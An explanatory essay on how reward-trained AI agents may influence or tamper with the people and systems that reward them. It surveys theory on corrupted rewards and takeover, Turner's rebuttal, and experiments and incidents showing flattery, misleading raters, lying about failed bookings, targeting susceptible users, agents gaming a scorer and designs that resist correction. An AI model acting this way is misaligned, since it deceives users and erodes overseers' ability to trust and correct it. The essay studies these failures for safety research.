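Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can do equally badly even if it tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. It cannot tell which rooms are corrupt, so it favours whichever observed reward seems most likely to mean a high true reward. In some worlds with the same observations, the room it chooses is one of the worst.

The agent learns a room's reward only while it is in that room, so if a frightened worker in the basement rates the basement highly, no one elsewhere can contradict her. Feedback given in one room about another could expose false ratings, provided that feedback is corrupt in few enough rooms.

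Both theorems describe the worst case. They show that some worlds consistent with the agent's observations would be disastrous, not that such worlds are common. A designer who knows that the basement is dangerous can also tell the robot. Still, the theorems show why the error bound for ordinary scoring mistakes helps little here. That bound is useful when each reward is nearly right, whereas in a corrupt state the observed reward can be 1 while the true reward is 0. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed rewards differ only slightly from true ones, but every example they had collected violated that assumption.

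### A person as the reward function

Everitt and Hutter apply this kind of analysis to their rater with the thumbs-up button. They draw a causal graph of how the state of the world leads to the reward she gives, and add arrows from the robot's action to each later stage. The examples in the table correspond to those arrows, except for the hostage case, which they treat as a limit of human raters.

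| What the robot acts on | Example | Why the reward goes up |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | It bangs its head against a wall to press the reward button on its head | The person plays no part in the reward |
| What the person sees | It slips flattering stories about itself into her news feed | She reports honestly on a false picture |
| The person's mind | It gives her a drug that makes her approve of everything, or false memories of its good deeds | Her judgement has changed |
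| The person's situation | It holds her record collection hostage | She knows the truth but is afraid to report it |

A careful, honest rater would be vulnerable to all four. Better eyesight or a clearer rating scale might help with the news feed but wouldn't protect her from a threat.

Everitt and Hutter also prove that any history with a reward of 1 at every step is optimal for such an agent, however it came about. Getting full reward by always doing excellent work and getting it by drugging the owner are therefore equally optimal. The objective neither favors nor penalizes the drug, so the agent's choice depends on which method produces reward more reliably.

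An agent with a programmed reward function may be able to avoid tampering with its reward by using its current function to evaluate any future in which it has altered that function. An agent rewarded by a live rater has no such function to consult. It could try to infer one from her past rewards, but Everitt and Hutter point out that rewards that may already be corrupt often fit several very different accounts of what she wants.

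Everitt and Hutter say that far from everyone agrees that the drug is fine if it makes her happy. They cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not only feel as if they were doing them. The objection from position depends on this point, because if the true reward were simply her satisfaction, however produced, a robot that satisfied her by deception would be aligned.

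### Would an advanced agent work this out?

The examples so far show that influence can be optimal, but not how an agent would learn this. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would find out by experiment. Reward is supposed to indicate something about the world, such as whether people are satisfied. But the agent may conclude that people wanted the reward itself to be sent, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute this.

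Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent could explain its past rewards in at least two ways:

- The reward is the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is further from the agent.
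- The reward is the number the camera sees. This is the proximal model.

Both models fit the past data perfectly, since the camera has always been pointed at the box. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent discards the distal model, in which reward depends on the number on the box. From then on, the best way to earn reward is to control what the camera sees.

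The magic box is perfectly accurate, so the argument does not depend on people being poor judges. With a human rater, the agent has more models to choose from. Suppose the soda-can robot loses reward whenever it breaks a mug. The cause may be the broken mug, the office worker's belief that the mug is broken, or her pressing a button. The robot can easily test this by hiding a broken mug in a cupboard. If her marks do not fall, the broken mug itself did not cause the loss, and the robot has learned something about influencing her.

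People would stop an agent they caught covering the camera, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent planning over a long period would first need to make sure nobody could interfere. In the interview, Cohen says such an agent would take over the world and use all available resources to protect its reward.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates and defends ("X-risk" means existential risk):

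1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information when the benefit exceeds the cost.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
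6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game if winning is possible.

Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of a machine that treats depression. To do better than a human therapist, the machine would have to generate possible causes at least as well as the therapist does. The assumption is plausible for agents that take on unfamiliar work, but a program that does one fixed task might never need hypotheses about where its reward comes from.

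The assumption that the agent plans rationally is less certain, since Cohen has designed a "pessimistic" agent that does not explore in this way. He also mentions agents trained to stay close to human behaviour, for example by a penalty for moving away from the original language model. He gives a 40% chance that the assumption fails for at least four in ten of the extremely advanced agents built by people who take no precautions in response to his argument, and only a 5% chance that it fails for nine in ten.

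Whether an agent takes the proximal model seriously depends on its environment. For a program that has only seen chess positions, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory about planet Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. The program would also struggle to test that theory by making chess moves. An agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of people and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity. In the mug example, the robot already has to predict the office worker's beliefs, for example to avoid bumping into her.

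One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent to reject the proximal model by covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replies that this correction also has to reach the agent through some physical channel, such as a button, so the agent can still believe that reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis is more complicated, and he thinks it would be worth studying whether enough such complications could make an agent ignore it.

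How much reward an agent gives up by experimenting depends mainly on how far ahead it looks. A three-step test matters little to an agent maximizing reward over the next million steps, but it takes up most of a five-step horizon. Experiments are also useless to an agent that has stopped learning. With a human rater, though, many tests sacrifice almost no reward. For example, a chatbot can phrase the same answer in two ways and see which one the rater prefers.

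The assumption about what is achievable seems the weakest as a general principle, because failing to prove that something is impossible is not much evidence that it is possible. Cohen suggests that sealing an agent and its operator in a room until the end of each task might make the assumption false. The claim about beating weaker opponents is nearly true by definition, since Cohen's essay defines dangerously advanced AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to.

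In the essay, Cohen puts the chance that such AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 39% or higher. He chose his probabilities to be generous to optimists, but they are personal estimates, and the final figure depends on many guesses about laws and politics.

The concern that an agent might influence its rater does not depend on the whole argument. Such influence is clearly physically possible, because people influence each other every day. Cohen doubts that lesser forms of tampering would benefit an agent, since people would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad. That is a good reason for an agent not to cover a camera, but a person who enjoys being flattered may never think that anything looks bad. In the worked example, an attempt with no risk of shutdown needs only an 8% chance of success to be worthwhile.

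### Does a trained agent pursue reward at all?

Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that tries to work out where its reward comes from and plans to get more of it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that reinforcement learning ordinarily produces such agents. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza for the reward.

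His argument is about what reward does inside a learning algorithm. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update after an action is the same as COACH's, with reward in place of the teacher's feedback. Reward is only a multiplier that determines how strongly the update reinforces the action the agent just took. The agent does not have to represent reward, predict it or want it. After training, a developer can remove the reward signal and the policy will still run.

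Suppose the office worker presses a button whenever the soda-can robot brings back a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to the can, such as recognising cans and driving towards them. If the robot never pressed the button itself during training, no update has strengthened pressing it. The robot might later learn that the button produces reward and still have no reason to press it, because this would be just another fact about the office, like the location of the printer.

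Turner objects to the premise that the agent selects its actions to get the reward signal. He can accept that the signal passes through a person and that the robot can influence her. He can also accept that influencing her would be the robot's optimal policy, since training may not find that policy. If winning her over takes five particular steps in order, and an untrained robot chooses at random among four actions at each step, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding on a given attempt.

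In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not learn a separate model of the environment to plan with. These methods include PPO, which developers have used to train language models on human feedback. The objection therefore does not cover an agent designed to predict future rewards and choose the plan with the highest total, like the one in the delusion-box argument.

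One reply is that training selects for whatever raises the reward signal, even if the agent never thinks about reward. Suppose that the robot ends each report on its work with either a plain sentence or a flattering one. The office worker gives an average of 0.60 after a plain ending and 0.65 after a flattering one. Let p be the probability of flattery, and let a single parameter control it through the logistic function. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average change in that parameter per report is

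0.1 × 0.05 × p × (1 − p)

If the robot starts out flattering her half the time, it will do so 90% of the time after about 2,700 reports. If it starts at 1%, it needs about 22,000 reports to reach 50%. If it never flatters her, the average change is zero and the habit never develops.

This example supports part of Turner's view, because the robot has no desire for reward and can only learn what it sometimes does already. But it also shows that an agent can influence the person giving the reward without such a desire. Flattery doesn't require a secret, multi-step plan either, because a slightly warmer sentence can earn a slightly better mark immediately, and training can build on that. An agent that learned language from human writing will probably flatter people sometimes before anyone rewards it for doing so.

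A different reply concerns tasks that an agent has to figure out as it goes. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what raises the score and do more of it. He argues that a policy that succeeds at this must be deliberately pursuing reward, and that an agent that has found this strategy useful in games would consider it elsewhere. Online critics said that the agent could use and revise its expectations about what counts as success in a game. Cohen sees no real difference between doing that and pursuing reward when the score is the measure of success.

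Turner seems right about the games, but it is less certain that his argument extends to other settings. An agent can learn to raise a score on a screen without learning to raise the number that updates its own parameters. Whether it would apply that strategy to the office worker's button depends on what it did in training and how it generalises. Calling the training "model-free" does not show that Turner is right, because such training can produce a network that makes predictions and plans internally, and those plans could be aimed at reward.

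Most people do not spend their lives maximising their brain's reward signals, and some of Cohen's critics take this as evidence that trained agents will not maximise theirs. Cohen answers that the comparison works only if people learn all their goals through reinforcement. Many human desires, such as sexual attraction, are at least partly innate.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might acquire its motives, offers an account between these positions, in which reward makes the agent learn to value whatever it was thinking about just beforehand. In the office, the robot puts a can in the bin, and the worker notices, smiles and then presses the button. The robot might come to want cans in the bin, but it might also come to want her smile. If she overlooks one can in five, her smile predicts the reward better than the can does, and learning may give it more of the credit.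 An agent that understands its own training could also come to value the reward itself.

A robot that wants smiles does not choose its actions to get the reward signal, so Byrnes's account agrees with Turner's on that premise. But the objection still applies with a small change, because a robot that wants the person giving the reward to smile has a reason to act on her whether or not the smile leads to reward.

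The table compares what each account would predict if the office worker went on holiday and left a working reward button within the robot's reach.

| Account | What the agent selects actions for | What happens to the premise | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | The reward signal | Accepted | Presses the button and guards it |
| Turner | Whatever training reinforced, such as collecting cans | Denied | Keeps collecting cans |
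| Selection by training | Habits that raised the signal, including flattery | Denied for the agent, but training still favours the signal | Collects cans and writes flattering reports |
| Byrnes | Things that preceded reward, such as smiles | Denied, with smiles in place of the signal | Looks for someone else to please |

While she is still in the office, these robots may be hard to tell apart, because any of them could have learned to compliment her.

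## Have trained systems learned to influence the people who reward them?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand on people's choices between short video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and an object, where it only seemed to grasp the object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

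The raters in this case were real people, and nobody seems to dispute what happened, but it is a single example in a simple simulation. The system also clearly influenced the raters without any strategy. In some early clips the hand presumably stopped in front of the object by chance, and the raters' choices reinforced that position, much as the office worker's marks reinforced flattery.

Influence on raters would look more like a strategy if a system changed its behaviour depending on who was rating it or what that person could check. It would be stronger evidence still if the system reasoned about how to get a good rating.

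### Raters who see only part of what happens

The camera hid the gap between the hand and the object, but a software assistant can hide much more because most of its work happens in the background. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the effects of training on comparisons when the rater sees only part of the agent's behaviour. They assume that she forms a belief about what probably happened and chooses by the return she expects under that belief.

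In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error has a return of −4, and one with a hidden error has −5, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. A rater who sees no message can't tell a hidden failure from an installation the assistant never attempted, which has a return of 0. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, she expects a return of −1. By the logistic formula, she then prefers the log with no error message to the log with one 95% of the time. She prefers the log with the error message more often than not only if she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

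Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the policy that is best by the true reward, the agent makes the rater overestimate its performance by more on average, and it looks better to her overall. They also define a less obvious failure, overjustification, in which the agent makes the rater underestimate its performance by less on average but earns less true reward. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

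Their example of overjustification is an installation that normally leaves no message when it succeeds. Suppose that a working package is worth 6, that a long success report subtracts 1 because it annoys the user, and that one attempt in ten fails with a visible error and is worth 0. The rater's trust is the probability she assigns, when she sees no message, to the installation having succeeded rather than never having been attempted.

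| | Quiet installation | Installation with long report | No installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average return | 5.4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Return the rater expects with 50% trust | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Return the rater expects with 90% trust | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Training favours long reports when the rater's trust is below 75%, and not installing the package at all when it is above. No level of trust makes the quiet installation look best, because doing nothing produces the same silence without the risk of an error message.

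Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best to the rater and the truly best policy are different, each being optimal only by its own standard. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and no randomness in what the rater sees. The reasoning is short. For any policy, on average,

return the rater expects − true return = overestimate − underestimate

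The policy that training favours looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its average overestimate minus its average underestimate must be larger. Either the average overestimate is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or the average underestimate is lower, which is overjustification. Neither definition depends on the agent's intentions, so deceptive inflation covers the robot hand as well as a deliberate lie.

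A learning algorithm could try to account for what the rater didn't see. In four simulated tests, the standard method never found the best policy, while a version that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. Outside a simulation, a designer would have to find out what raters believe. Even then, some of the raters' preferences may remain unknown. For example, after a successful software installation, the user sees the same thing whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the designer can't tell from her choices how much she would mind.

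### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes language models better at convincing people of false claims. They used 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by now, on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

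For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

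Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs. The raters had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They could consult the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
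|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training led raters to approve more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the worst case, raters were wrong about 58.5% of questions that had only two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on each reading question and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

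The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and supported them with selective quotations or invented statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

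These results can arise without a model intending to mislead. If a reward model can't distinguish sound arguments from persuasive ones, training on its scores will favour persuasion, and if reward depends only on easy tests, training will favour programs that pass them. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. A detector that had identified deliberately planted misbehaviour in another model did little better than chance on the model trained to write programs. That model may have had no internal representation of misleading anyone, but the detector could have failed for other reasons.

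### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this experiment and found serious problems in its code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the program cut them to fewer than 500 during training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage.

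The model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one. The model could still learn to sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the setup that used the general reward model by supplying the full passages, using a newer model that could read them, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it learned very little, but unlike in the original setup, its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. So the original pattern depended partly on the missing text and partly on the old model or the way the researchers prompted it.

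A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team argues that shortened inputs are common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues answer that Wen's paper never mentions this choice, and they see the problems as bugs.

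The critique makes it much harder to cite the reading experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It does not overturn the measurements of the raters, since it did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model. The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The programming result still comes from ten students, and its reward came from a program that imitated human raters.

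Both sides agree that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and their exchange suggests that this is likely to happen when the reward source cannot check an answer. It can then only reward how good the answer looks, as Lang and colleagues' theory predicts. The same would apply to a person with three minutes to judge a claim about 5,000 tokens of text.

### Singling out susceptible users

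Paid raters usually judge answers to prompts that somebody else wrote, whereas a chatbot's users judge answers to their own prompts, which give the model information about the person judging it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Carroll and his fellow critics of Wen's experiment stress that this feedback differs from that of paid raters.

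Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations with simulated users, another language model gave the users' thumbs up or down, and the researchers retrained the first model on the results. They created four situations in which harmful behaviour could earn approval:

- A user with a self-destructive habit wants encouragement.
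- A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight.
- A user wonders whether to try something harmful.
- A user asks a political question that reveals his or her opinion.

In all four, the model learned or increased the harmful behaviour, often within a few rounds. In the booking case, it falsely told users that the booking had succeeded, an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead. The researchers then used another AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but discouraged more users from making them, which is harder to detect.

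The most worrying result came from the version with the self-destructive habits, when the researchers made only some users susceptible and had the rest give good ratings for good advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their habits while advising everyone else properly.

The rarity of susceptible users offers little protection. Suppose that encouragement earns a reward of 1 from a susceptible user and 0 from anyone else, and that good advice earns the reverse.

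| Policy | Average reward with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 |
| Give everyone good advice | 0.98 |
| Encourage only susceptible users | 1.00 |

Singling out susceptible users adds only 0.02 to the average reward, so a developer watching the average might not notice. But for each of those users, the two replies still differ in reward by 1. If the model can recognise these users from what they write, training on their conversations pushes its behaviour towards them in one direction. The other 98% of users do little to oppose this, so the rarity of susceptible users mostly slows the learning.

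Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data to the training improved some of these scores but did little to reduce the harm.

This comes closer to a strategy than the robot hand does, because the model treats people differently according to how they will respond. But selection can also produce a rule that depends on the user. Williams and colleagues looked for further evidence by having one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. They tested it on pairs of users who differed only in the traits that marked one as susceptible. In its reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often proposed manipulating or deceiving people for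 their own benefit. In rare cases, it stated a harmful aim outright.

The researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning, so these arguments appeared without direct reward. The model seems to have learned to excuse the behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so that reasoning can't establish whether the model was following a plan.

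The conversations lasted one or two turns, and just one in the version with susceptible users. Each reply received feedback immediately, so myopic training would not have prevented the result. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training rather than to longer conversations being safer.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what these users would approve of. The researchers admit that one situation is unrealistic, because users who take the harmful advice then enjoy the experience and give better ratings. The experiment shows what training can do if a few people reward harmful answers, but not how many real people would do so. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when the researchers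 trained them the same way.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version, whose release was completed on April 25, 2025, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Within days, OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

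OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the resulting sycophancy.

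A small change in weighting can be enough to reverse what training favours. Suppose that the main signal scores a balanced answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, and users score the flattering answer 0.2 higher. If user feedback has a weight w and the main signal has the remaining 1 − w, the advantage of the balanced answer is

0.1 × (1 − w) − 0.2 × w = 0.1 − 0.3w

Training favours balance when the weight w is below one third and flattery when it is above. OpenAI has not given the real weights in either account, so nobody outside the company can tell how close its training was to such a threshold.

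Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations had shown no problems, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. Flattery that won approval in training would also win it in the trial. The expert testers were a more independent check because they compared the model with OpenAI's written principles and their own judgement, and they did notice something.

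Over the weekend it became clear to OpenAI that something was wrong. On Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then promised several changes:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the numerical results look good.
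- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Expert testers' impressions count for more, and some updates get an extra trial with volunteers.
- Feedback used in training gives more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI did not say it would stop using thumbs-up data. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks any use of this data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

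This is the best evidence that influence over raters can reach a widely used product. Real users gave the feedback, it was part of the reward, and OpenAI reported the connection even though it had reason to deny it. The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so the accounts don't establish how sycophantic the model would have been without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Agreeable answers earned better ratings and training made them more common, but neither account contains evidence that the model was following a strategy.

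### Interest in the scorer itself

In all of these cases the systems influenced how a real or simulated person judged their work, but none interfered with the process that turns a judgement into reward. Influencing judgements may lead to such interference. Williams and colleagues found that habits learned in one of their situations often carried over to others. They also discuss a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues led models through a carefully designed series of tasks, from sycophancy towards tampering with reward. The models very rarely tampered with it.

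More recent agents have shown much more interest in how they are scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a security test in July 2026 worked together on ways to fool their automatic scorer, and that their attack on the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked.

This case is the closest to a strategy of those described here. The agents reasoned explicitly about what the scorer would check and planned around it, although some of their beliefs about the scorer were false. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. This fits the earlier office worker calculation, where influence has the greatest advantage when honest work brings little reward.

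This is not yet a case of an agent manipulating the person who rewards it, because the scorer was automatic. The score was also for a test, so it may not have been used as a reward to train the agents afterwards. Turner could say that they had learned to pursue passing scores rather than reward. But the agents expected an AI model to read the record of their work and do part of the scoring, so they were already planning around what a reader would believe. They would have a similar reason to manage what a human rater sees if she depended on the same kind of record.

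## Can training stop influence over the rater from paying?

An agent is rewarded for influencing a rater only if the learning algorithm credits the resulting feedback to the behaviour that caused it. Researchers have tried several ways of preventing this credit while still taking the reward from people. The crudest is to have people finish giving feedback before the agent starts training.

### Freezing the reward model

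Suppose the office worker compares a few thousand clips of the soda-can robot, and the developers fit a reward model to her choices. They then freeze the model and use it to train the robot while she is on holiday. The robot can't influence her during training, so taking five steps to win her over would not increase its reward, however high its discount factor.

Freezing the reward model stops any new influence over the rater from changing its scores, but the effects of earlier influence remain. If the rater preferred flattering reports when she made her choices, the frozen model will keep scoring flattery higher, with no one checking its scores.

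The reward model also becomes less accurate as training changes the agent's behaviour, because it learned from feedback on earlier behaviour. This happened with Christiano's Pong agent, and Everitt and colleagues give this problem as a reason to keep collecting feedback during training.

A frozen reward model still depends on its input, which the agent may be able to change. If the model scores pictures from a robot's camera, the robot could tape a photograph of a full recycling bin over the lens. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. A robot that has covered its own lens still believes that the bin is empty. But somebody then has to find the belief "the bin is full" inside the agent, and that belief may be unreadable and may change form as the agent learns.

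Developers can compromise by working in rounds, freezing the reward model while the agent trains and then refitting it to the rater's new choices. The agent cannot influence the rater during a round, but she sees clips of its latest behaviour between rounds. If she prefers a clip that flatters her, the next reward model will reward flattery. Working in rounds slows this influence and gives people time to spot it, but the agent can still gain from it.

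### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that keeps receiving feedback but always plans with the reward function it has now. At each step it does the following:

1. It works out its current reward function from all the feedback so far.
2. It predicts which states each possible plan would lead to.
3. It scores all those states with the current function, even if the plan would change the function along the way.
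4. It takes the first action of the best plan, receives any new feedback and starts again.

Their running example is a grid where an agent earns +1 per step for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock. Two squares of the grid store these reward values, and stepping on one flips the sign of its value. Suppose the grid has one diamond and three rocks. An ordinary agent can flip the value for rocks to +1, move all four objects into the goal area and earn 4 per step instead of 1. An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function scores the same plan at 1 − 3 = −2 per step, so it doesn't flip the value.

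For this to work, the agent must be able to look up the current reward of any state it can imagine. Learning to predict the reward signal from experience is not enough, because an agent that has stepped on the square by accident will correctly predict that flipping the sign raises the signal. A person who gives live ratings doesn't provide a function the agent can look up either, so the design requires a reward model.

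The agent must also make an assumption about its own future. If it predicts that new feedback will change its goals, it has an incentive to prevent that change. Everitt and colleagues add two people to the grid. The expert correctly says which items the user wants, and the fool is happy with anything. Suppose there is one diamond and one rock, and the user is equally likely to want or not want each.

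| Whom the agent asks | Average reward it observes | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1 | 1 |
| The fool | 2 | 0 |

An ordinary agent with a reward model therefore asks the fool. An agent that plans with its current reward function, and foresees that feedback would change it, avoids both the fool and the expert. In a version where the two chase the agent to give their opinions, it runs away from both. Once one of them catches it, it flees only from the other, even if the other is the expert. Planning this way stops the agent from seeking flattering feedback, but it also makes the agent resist correction.

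The alternative is an agent that plans as if its reward function will never change. It has no reason to seek or avoid feedback, so it receives feedback, correct or incorrect, only by chance. This design works if correct feedback is much more likely to reach the agent than incorrect feedback.

An agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward function can still act against the user's wishes. Everitt and colleagues imagine a user who wants a million diamonds and an agent that can start a diamond-making process nobody can stop. Even if the agent predicts that the user will change its reward function after the millionth diamond, it starts the process, because its current function only counts diamonds. It also wouldn't repair a broken feedback button. The reward model therefore has to be good enough to penalize any plan that takes control away from the user.

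Neither version helps if the current function already rewards the wrong thing. If the model has learned from the office worker's feedback that her smiles are good, plans to make her smile will score well without the robot changing the function.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

The trip to the fool is an example of a more general fault, which Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define precisely in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as a reward function. A child who aims to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, and a child who aims to be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for becoming one.

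If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother. The child learns nothing by asking, since it already knew both answers. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine how likely each reward function is to be right, and the agent's actions affect only what it finds out about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

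| What the child knows about the parents | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but on which career is a coin toss | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each gives an independent, random answer | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 2 and asking the father doesn't change it. A child who knows what each parent will answer still asks the mother, because 10 − 2 = 8 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet if banking was the right goal, asking the mother lowered the reward from 10 to 8, and if medicine was right, from 1 to −1.

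Unriggable processes can also go wrong. In another of Armstrong's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and normally the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions. Each function is equally likely whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps will be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

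A robot that can choose whether a strict or a lenient colleague marks its work is in much the same position as the child with two predictable parents. Everitt and colleagues describe a way to remove the advantage of choosing the lenient one. The agent scores each plan by the feedback people would have given if a simple, safe policy had been in control:

1. The agent predicts what will happen under the plan, including the feedback it will receive.
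2. From everything it has learned, it works out what feedback the safe policy would have received.
3. It derives a reward function from that hypothetical feedback.
4. It scores the plan's actual outcome with this function.

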